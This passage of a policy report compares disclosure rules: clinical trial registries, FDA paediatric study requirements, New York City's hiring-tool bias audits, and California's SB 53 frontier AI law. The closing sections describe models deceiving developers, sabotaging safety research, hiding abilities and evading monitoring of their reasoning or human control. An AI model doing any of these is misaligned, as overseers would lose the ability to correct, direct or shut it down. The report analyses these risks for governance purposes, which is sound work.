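The record is less useful if the sponsor creates it late. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials connected with seven Californian universities and found that researchers had registered 64% of the trials by the month they started. The share rose from 52% of trials completed in 2014 to 71% of those completed in 2017. The law required results to be reported for only 8% of the trials, so journals, funders and the universities probably did more than the FDA to bring about the improvement.

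In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared registry entries with journal articles for 94 large, late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017. They found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials, even after excluding race and ethnicity. This frequently cited figure is weak evidence of outcome switching, because most of the discrepancies were of other kinds.

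The two sources reported the primary outcome differently for 20 of the 94 trials. In 19 of these, the outcome was the same but the numbers differed, and in the other the outcome itself was different. Many of the differences across all categories were small. Researchers might, for example, have updated their analysis after posting the results or included slightly different groups of patients. The 74% also includes cases where the two sources could not be compared, such as when one gave the average age and the other gave the number of patients in each age band.

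The reporting of serious adverse events is more worrying. The two sources disagreed about these events in 24 trials and used incompatible formats in another 28, so a doctor often could not confirm a drug's harms by comparing them.

One switched outcome in 94 probably underestimates how often switching happens. Talebi and colleagues compared articles with the results on the registry and do not report checking older versions of the entries, so a sponsor that had changed the outcome in both places would have appeared consistent. The sponsors in the sample had also both posted their results and published in a leading journal, which likely makes them more careful than most.

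### Whether the registry's fields led to new data

The registry's compulsory fields are a more direct test of whether documentation leads to measurement, because a sponsor that has to report a characteristic of its participants may start recording it. *Second thoughts on the final rule* (Cahan and Anand, 2017) explains that FDAAA required sponsors to report at least the age and sex of participants. The Final Rule added race or ethnicity, and any measurement from the start of the trial that the sponsor used in analysing the primary outcome.

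Cahan and Anand analysed 16,660 trials that had posted participants' baseline characteristics by September 2015, before the Final Rule. Sex appeared in 98% of them and age in 93%. The most common format for race and ethnicity appeared in 13%, weight in 4% and smoking status in 1%. Sponsors evidently reported what was required and often nothing more.

Researchers had usually collected more participant characteristics than they entered in the registry. In a sample of 30 trials, the journal articles listed an average of 13.6 characteristics, while the registry listed 6.6. For a typical trial, then, completing the registry meant copying part of a table that the researchers had already made. Cahan and Anand found age reported in 178 different ways, as one would expect if sponsors pasted in whatever they had. Almost any trial records age and sex anyway, because researchers need them to decide who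 can take part.

Some sponsors may have had to calculate new figures from data they already had. For the registry, a company whose article lists serious adverse events by type might have to add up the number of patients affected. That is new measurement in a narrow sense, and it takes very little work.

The fields for race and ethnicity are the most likely to have led sponsors to collect new data, since many trials did not report them. Talebi and colleagues found them in both the registry and the article for only 35 of their 94 trials. But the registry's form lets sponsors state that they did not collect race or ethnicity, so even here they are not required to collect the data. A researcher could test for an effect by comparing how often trials recorded race before and after January 2017, using trials outside the law as the comparison group. An increase only among covered trials would be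 good evidence that a reporting requirement alone had led sponsors to collect new data.

There is no sign that reporting rules led companies to run more trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies supporting each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. The Final Rule also took effect in 2017, so companies could in principle have been avoiding studies they would have to report. A simpler explanation is that the FDA had become more flexible about the evidence it would accept, so companies that could win approval with one study had less reason to pay for a second.

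## Paediatric drug trials that US law requires

US law lets the FDA order a company to run a trial of a medicine in children, whereas the rules on registering trials and reporting results don't require a company to run any.

Children need their own trials because their bodies may process a drug differently from an adult's, and the same disease can look different in a child. Companies nevertheless tested most drugs only on adults, and doctors prescribed them to children at their own discretion. A drug's label is the official text that tells doctors who can take it and at what dose. Before 1997, according to the FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had labels with no information specific to children. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007) that about two-thirds of drugs prescribed for children had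 still not been studied and labelled for paediatric use.

An earlier rule had failed to fix this. From 1979 the FDA required companies to run trials in children before they put paediatric information on a label, according to the timeline in the FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025). A company could comply without running any trials in children by leaving that information off the label, and apparently most did. The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes manufacturers as reluctant to test drugs in children. They had little commercial reason to, since doctors could prescribe the drugs to children anyway.

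### The incentive and the requirement

In 1997 Congress began to reward companies for paediatric studies with a longer monopoly, and it renewed this arrangement in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002. The FDA sends a company a written request describing the studies it wants. If the company agrees and completes them properly, it can get paediatric exclusivity, which keeps generic copies off the market for six more months, even if the drug doesn't work in children.

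Suppose the company with the blood pressure drug makes $300 million a year from it, and generic copies would reduce this to $60 million. Six more months without generics would be worth $120 million, so the company would be willing to spend $20 million on trials in children. If the drug made only $20 million a year, falling to $4 million with generics, the six months would be worth $8 million and the company would do better not to run the trials.

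The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) of 2003 required paediatric studies for many drugs. The FDA had introduced a similar requirement by regulation in 1998, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that this exceeded the agency's authority, as Karst (2026) recounts in *The Dark Side of PREA*. PREA applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration.

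The company must send the FDA a paediatric study plan, normally within 60 days of a meeting that follows its mid-stage trials in adults. The FDA has 90 days to respond, the company then has 90 days to negotiate and submit an agreed plan, and the FDA has another 30 days to confirm it. The FDA can waive the studies, for example if they would be impossible to carry out, or defer them until after it has approved the drug for adults. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, are exempt, apart from some cancer drugs.

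Under both laws, the company must add the results to the label whether they are positive, negative or inconclusive. PREA therefore requires companies both to test their drugs in children and to disclose the results.

### How much of the testing was new

The FDA attributes 1,313 paediatric label changes between 1998 and 2024 to these laws and two related programmes.

| Source of the label change | Number |
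|---|---|
| PREA alone | 838 |
| Exclusivity alone | 261 |
| Both | 132 |
| The 1998 regulation | 48 |
| Government-funded studies of off-patent drugs | 34 |

At the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), the head of its paediatric office, Dionna Green, concluded from these figures that requiring studies does far more for paediatric drug development than the incentive. The requirement has produced more label changes, but PREA applies automatically to many applications, while the FDA issued only 96 written requests in the five years to June 2020. Companies accepted 92 of them, according to the agency's report to Congress, *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*. The incentive may work just as well as the requirement for drugs that receive a request, though companies accept so many requests partly because the FDA tends to ask for studies they are willing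 to do.

Older figures also suggest that completed studies lead to label changes. According to FDA Law Blog's summary of GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011), all 130 products with studies completed and reviewed since 2007 had label changes. By June 2010, companies had studied 50 products under the incentive and earned exclusivity for 44.

Most of the required studies were probably new measurements. Companies could already sell these drugs to adults, and there had been few trials in children during the decades without a requirement. Companies also rarely had finished results to republish. Of 96 paediatric approvals that the FDA's main drug centre examined for 2017 to 2020, only six involved products with any paediatric information on their original label.

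A change to the rules for cancer drugs allows a more direct comparison. The FDA used to waive most paediatric studies of these drugs because children seldom get the cancers that adults do. Since August 2020, the requirement has depended on whether a drug acts on a molecular target that also matters in a childhood cancer. Companies had planned 73 paediatric studies under the new rule by June 2025, and the FDA could have required only 14 of them under the old one.

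The change produced at most the other 59 studies, because companies might have run some of them voluntarily. Between 2015 and 2020, the FDA approved and labelled 16 cancer drugs for children. It credits four to the exclusivity incentive and one to PREA, so companies apparently did the studies for the other 11 without either. The 59 studies are also only planned, and many planned paediatric studies finish late or not at all.

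Orphan drugs are another sign that some testing would happen anyway. The FDA found that more than a third of approved orphan uses relevant to children needed more paediatric information on the label. The rest had enough, although PREA had not required it. But the American Academy of Pediatrics told an FDA meeting that 50 to 75% of orphan diseases occur in children. A company that develops a drug for such a disease often needs to sell it for use in children, unlike the maker of a typical blood pressure drug.

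### Waivers, deferrals and late studies

The GAO found that the FDA had granted a full or partial waiver or a deferral for more than half of the applications it received under PREA, with 237 waivers and 131 deferrals. Many waivers are sensible, since some drugs treat diseases of old age that children don't get. Deferrals cause more trouble, because they let a company start selling its drug to adults before it completes the required paediatric study.

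Hwang and colleagues examined the post-approval paediatric studies that the FDA required for 114 new drugs and new uses approved from 2007 to 2014. HealthDay's *Few mandatory pediatric postmarketing studies completed* (2018) reports that companies had completed 33.8% of these studies after a median of 6.8 years.

*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers the 552 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023, of which 179 came with at least one paediatric study requirement. The researchers excluded 13 drugs that companies later discontinued, which left 338 required studies, 222 of them due by the end of 2024. They counted a study as complete once the company had submitted its report.

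| Main purpose of the study | Due | Completed | Completed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the drug works | 103 | 48 (47%) | 20 (19%) |
| Safety | 70 | 39 (56%) | 20 (29%) |
| How the body handles and responds to the drug | 49 | 35 (71%) | 14 (29%) |
| All | 222 | 122 (55%) | 54 (24%) |

The rise from 34% to 55% comes from how McGonigle and colleagues measured completion, not from greater diligence by companies. They followed the studies for longer, a median of 9.1 years, and left out those not yet due. They estimated completion five years after approval at 25%, against 27% in the earlier study. Ten years after approval, companies should have completed 92% of the studies but had completed about 60%. Completion looks no better for drugs approved from 2015 to 2021. Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports that 53% of those with paediatric requirements still had ongoing studies after a median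 of 5.6 years.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Few children have any given disease, parents may be wary of trials, and a family that can get the drug from its doctor has little reason to accept a chance of receiving a placebo. McGonigle and colleagues found that 57% of the studies due by 2024 had received an extension or been replaced by a study with a later deadline. The FDA's published reasons for these changes are often too vague to show whether a company tried hard enough. For example, the agency required two paediatric studies of rolapitant, a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy, when it approved the drug. It modified them in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without a public explanation.

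A company that cannot refuse a test can still delay it, which may be a way to avoid measurement. When a required study led to a first approval for children, the new information reached the label an average of 5.7 years after the drug's original approval, compared with 8.3 years when the study showed that the drug was unsafe or didn't work in children. Companies may have been slower with studies they expected to go badly, but only seven drugs had such negative findings, and the trials that failed may have been harder to run.

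### Weak penalties, and the change in 2026

Until this year the FDA could do little about a late paediatric study. It could publish a noncompliance letter and, in theory, treat the drug as misbranded and ask a court to stop its sale or allow its seizure. The law ruled out fines, and it still prevents the FDA from withdrawing a drug's approval over a missing study.

The FDA's letters about late studies seem to have had little effect. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, followed 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 65 were behind schedule at some point, and the FDA sent letters about nine. Companies later completed two of the nine, while the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The FDA can send a letter only after the final deadline has passed, even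 if it has known for years that a company was missing earlier ones.

On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed a spending package that included new penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul. The FDA can seek fines if a company has lacked due diligence, after sending it a letter and giving it 45 days to reply. Under the text the House of Representatives passed as the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, the penalties apply only to failures at least 180 days after the law's enactment, or from August 2026. It is too early to tell whether the penalties will speed up studies, and the FDA has never used its similar power over unreported trial results.

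Karst points out that a company might get around PREA because applications for generic drugs are exempt. It could seek approval for a generic copy of its own drug, give up the original approval and sell the copy under the old brand name. He knows of no case in which the FDA has approved such a copy, and the company would need to produce much of the supporting data again. A company can also avoid the penalties by taking the drug off the market, but children would then lose access to the drug and the study would still not be done.

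### The requirement and the incentive compared

PREA works best for new drugs whose adult use also matters for children. If a company seeks approval to treat high blood pressure in adults, the FDA can require a study of high blood pressure in children, but not of another childhood disease the drug might treat. A written request can cover orphan drugs and any use of the active ingredient, including uses the company isn't pursuing in adults.

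However, the incentive is worth nothing once a drug has lost its protection from generics, and little if the drug sells poorly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, therefore pays for studies of older drugs. Its budget for this has stayed at $25 million a year, which the American Academy of Pediatrics says is too little for the large trials needed to show whether a drug works.

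Neither law clearly produces results faster. The FDA reports an average of about six years between a drug's approval and the addition of paediatric information to its label, but does not give separate figures for the two laws. A company that wants exclusivity must finish its studies before its existing protection runs out, and one declined a written request because too little time remained. But the extra six months come at the end of that protection, so finishing years early earns no additional reward. Under PREA, finishing late had almost no consequences for a company until this year.

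Under the requirement, the company pays for the study. Karst argues that this can make a profitable drug unprofitable, although he gives no figures. Under the incentive, patients and insurers pay through six more months of brand-name prices, and the amount depends on the drug's sales rather than on the cost of the study or its value to children. They can also pay for studies that a company was already required to do. Four of the 37 products that qualified for exclusivity between July 2017 and June 2020 did so after the FDA sent a noncompliance letter about the studies. The agency regards these cases as rare and does not think they reveal a loophole.

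### What made the duty workable

Under PREA, companies negotiate with the FDA over what counts as a study. Between January 2015 and June 2020, they submitted 1,577 paediatric plans to the FDA, which agreed to 1,242 and formally disagreed with 85. Others were still under review or carried over between years. Negotiation makes it harder for a company to satisfy the law with a token test, but outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the agreed studies are. McGonigle and colleagues found that approval letters gave few details of sample sizes or designs.

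The FDA also has leverage over companies because it can insist on a paediatric study before it approves a drug, but it loses most of that leverage when it defers the study. The EU has a similar law, and *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that companies there had completed 38% of required paediatric studies after a median of seven years. Studies planned to finish after a drug's first approval were 89% less likely to be completed than those planned to finish before it. Regulators probably defer the harder studies, which would explain some of this gap, but companies also have less reason to hurry once they can sell the drug.

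Doctors and regulators often agree on what a drug trial should measure, whereas there is less agreement on what alignment evaluations should measure. A trial of a blood pressure drug in children can measure their blood pressure, and a dosing study can measure how much of the drug is in their blood. When there is no suitable outcome to measure, the FDA considers it reasonable to delay a written request for a study, because an earlier request would probably not get the study done sooner.

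## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for race and sex bias every year and to publish the results. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city wrote two similar formulas for all the software the law covers, whereas the FDA negotiates a separate plan for each drug that a company must study in children.

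### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It does not apply to the vendors that build most of these tools, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The law covers only tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. A 2023 rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) further limits coverage to cases where the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

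Two employers can therefore have different duties when they use the same CV-scoring software. Suppose one gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a written test and an interview 30% each. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the others. If the second employer weights all three equally, the law does not apply.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected. The impact ratio is that share divided by the highest share for any group.

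| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 30% | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

The auditor repeats this for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of those categories and sex. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this measure because employers often set their cut-off somewhere else. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

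The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The tool in the table has a ratio of 0.75, but Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using it after publishing that figure. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published ratio could help someone sue the employer under them.

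### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. After checking the findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

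The sample came mainly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. It also included employers the researchers had found in a pilot search for audits, so 5% may be too high for employers in general. The count of notices may be too low because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers sent by email.

An employer that has not posted an audit may still be complying with the law. It might not use an automated hiring tool, or it might have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to apply. Other employers may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden their audit or posted it somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers,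 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many of them may be right, but to check, an outsider would need to know how each one makes its hiring decisions.

The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rule. Vendors and hiring platforms thought the law was too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted companies' internal teams to do the audits. The city kept the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, although civil society groups warned that employers would use it to exempt themselves.

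### How auditors got their numbers

The arithmetic is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their audit firm built to do this. Getting the data is much harder, because the law makes the employer responsible for testing but the vendor often holds the data the auditor needs. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023, and several said that vendors had been reluctant to release data or that confidentiality agreements had hindered access.

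Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit can leave out particular periods if it discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, though the auditor would not do so.

Some clients had never recorded their applicants' race or sex, and a few thought this meant their tools could not be biased. Auditors said guessing these characteristics from names was still common, although the city prohibits it. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split between men and women because that is roughly the split in the US population.

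Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants, which can greatly change the ratios. Suppose the tool in the table also assessed 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 24 of 120 women and the ratio is 0.5. If all 40 were women whom it selected, it selected 64 of 120, a higher rate than for men. Gerchick and colleagues made similarly extreme assumptions about real audits and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the people with missing data resemble the rest.

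### Results that employers kept private

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have advised this, though they have no direct evidence of it. Withholding an audit could save an employer money, because a year of daily fines at the highest rate comes to $547,500 and a federal discrimination case could cost far more. The law does not protect employers that publish from such a case. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and it may have stopped using the tool.

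The results that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits from 44 reports, covering the period up to early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings are closer than they appear, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. But low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, and many audits leave out small groups, so the number of ratios per audit is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

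Employers can reasonably object that some low ratios are due to chance. In the example audit in the city's rule, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 women. This avoids misleading figures, but it also means the audits provide the least information about Indigenous applicants.

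### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place.

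Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCI carried out the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, on matters such as auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 had published audits, so neither review could have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

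DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Limited resources are a fair explanation for relying on complaints, but two complaints are poor evidence of compliance because applicants often don't know that a tool has assessed them.

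The City of New York has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study and public report on how such tools affect employees. Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and disclose, whereas Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### How many of the tests were new

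Clients' reactions to their results are the best evidence that the audits produced new measurements. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, saying that clients first insisted they had sent the wrong data and then despaired. An employer that already knew its impact ratios is unlikely to have been so surprised. Another auditor complained that the city had changed the measure for scoring tools from the average to the median partway through, which caused delays and extra work. At least some auditors were evidently calculating the figure because the city required it.

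However, the 116 published audits represent fewer than 116 new tests. The impact ratio comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, so some large employers had probably already calculated similar figures privately. Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several users of a tool, provided they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue.

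Other audits measured very little. The rule allows auditors to use test data when there is not enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores reveal nothing about how the tool treats real people. The annual requirement did not always lead to new measurement. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

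A count of published audits misses any that employers commissioned but kept private. Withholding those audits breaks the law's publication requirement, but they are still tests that employers might not otherwise have paid for. The number of published audits could therefore be higher or lower than the number of new tests.

Employers avoid measurement mostly by staying outside the law's scope. They cannot legally use a covered tool untested, but they can give its score slightly less weight or stop using it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it did not use such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. The researchers regard this kind of reconsideration as one of the law's more promising effects. It might protect applicants from a biased tool, but the recruiters who make the decisions instead could be more biased, and the law does not require anyone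 to test them.

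## California's frontier AI transparency law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law uses two numerical thresholds to determine which AI developers it covers, and each developer then writes its own rules for assessing risk. New York City took roughly the opposite approach with its bias audits, prescribing the formula but leaving employers to work out whether the law applied to them.

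### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have more duties, and only they face fines.

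The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

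| Duty | Applies to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers | Report-only |
| Publish basic information about each new model | All frontier developers | Report-only |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large developers | Report-only |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers | Report-only |
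| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Report-only |
| Follow the published framework | Large developers | Test duty only where the framework promises a test |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risk that a model will evade human oversight inside the company. The developer must publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report's basic items include the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report, so a company that already published system cards had little new to write.

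The law does not specify any test that developers must run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could answer that it does not assess them. The statute may be slightly stricter, because it defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate these risks, and a company that assessed nothing might not have a valid framework. But a company can assess the risks through a discussion among its experts, without testing the model.

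### A duty to keep one's own promises

The most unusual part of the law, in the last row of the table, is that it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to ask the model 200 virology questions before every release and have three biologists mark the answers, while another promises that its experts will consider biological risks. If neither developer asks any virology questions, only the first has broken the law.

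A developer that has promised a test in its framework could also delete the promise. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no regulator has to accept the justification. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to avoid measurement by promising fewer tests when they draft their frameworks. The incentive may be weak, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

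The duty to report on internal use also has a gap. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The summaries are confidential, and the annual public reports due from 2027 will cover only incidents and whistleblowers, so neither will show outsiders whether this duty led to new assessments.

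The incident rules do more to protect testing. Developers have 15 days to file a report after discovering that a model has deceived them to get around their controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Without that exemption, a developer that tested for deception would have to file a report whenever a test provoked it. Deception in ordinary use is not exempt, but because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its models less closely will have less to report.

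Earlier proposals would have required more. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, called for safety testing and annual outside audits, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, made developers publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these among the provisions that legislators removed or weakened to address opponents' concerns.

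### Anthropic's two documents

The legislature stated in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many other companies already did. Any new measurement would therefore have to go beyond these existing practices.

Anthropic has had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. That policy is still voluntary, but in December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, so it mainly repackages them.

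In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has repeatedly accused AI companies of breaking their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That promise was in the voluntary policy, so the state apparently had no grounds to object under SB 53.

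A more charitable explanation for the two documents is that a company's lawyers may want the legal document to contain only promises the company is sure it can keep, while its safety staff want somewhere to set out more ambitious ones. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy describes what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond what the law requires. If every published promise became binding, companies might publish fewer. Under either explanation, the law does not cover the more detailed commitments.

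### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework required models with this rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

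In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that proxy tests and its experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for long autonomous tasks. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

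OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and was still developing better tests. SB 53 would most plausibly produce new measurement by giving companies a reason to develop convincing tests. A company has that reason if its framework is binding and requires expensive safeguards unless a test shows they are unnecessary. But the incentive depends on who has to accept the evidence. In this case, OpenAI judged its own proxies good enough, and no outside body had to agree before the release.

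### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official safety framework under SB 53 and a summary of its framework for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI described it as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific legal obligations. OpenAI also still has its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI now broke only the Preparedness Framework, it might not be violating SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, though the law's ban on misleading statements could still apply.

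The new framework sets three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The tiers combine how well a model performs difficult work with how well it can deceive.

| Tier | Performance | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
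| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection in a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself, and warns that they may change substantially. The tiers include no scores or named tests, and no rule for classifying a model that outperforms every expert but is poor at deception.

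The tiers mostly describe capabilities, whereas alignment evaluations usually measure how a model tends to behave. A model could be in tier 2 because it can hide a flaw in a program from an expert reviewer, even if it does so only when a tester asks. Another model in the same tier might do it often. Assigning a tier would therefore provide useful information about a model but wouldn't establish whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

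Tier 3 is also hard to identify, because if monitoring can't detect a model's attempts to evade control, the results will look the same as for a model that makes none. OpenAI would have to infer that a model had reached tier 3 from other evidence, such as how often it could fool monitors when researchers told it to try.

### The September complaint

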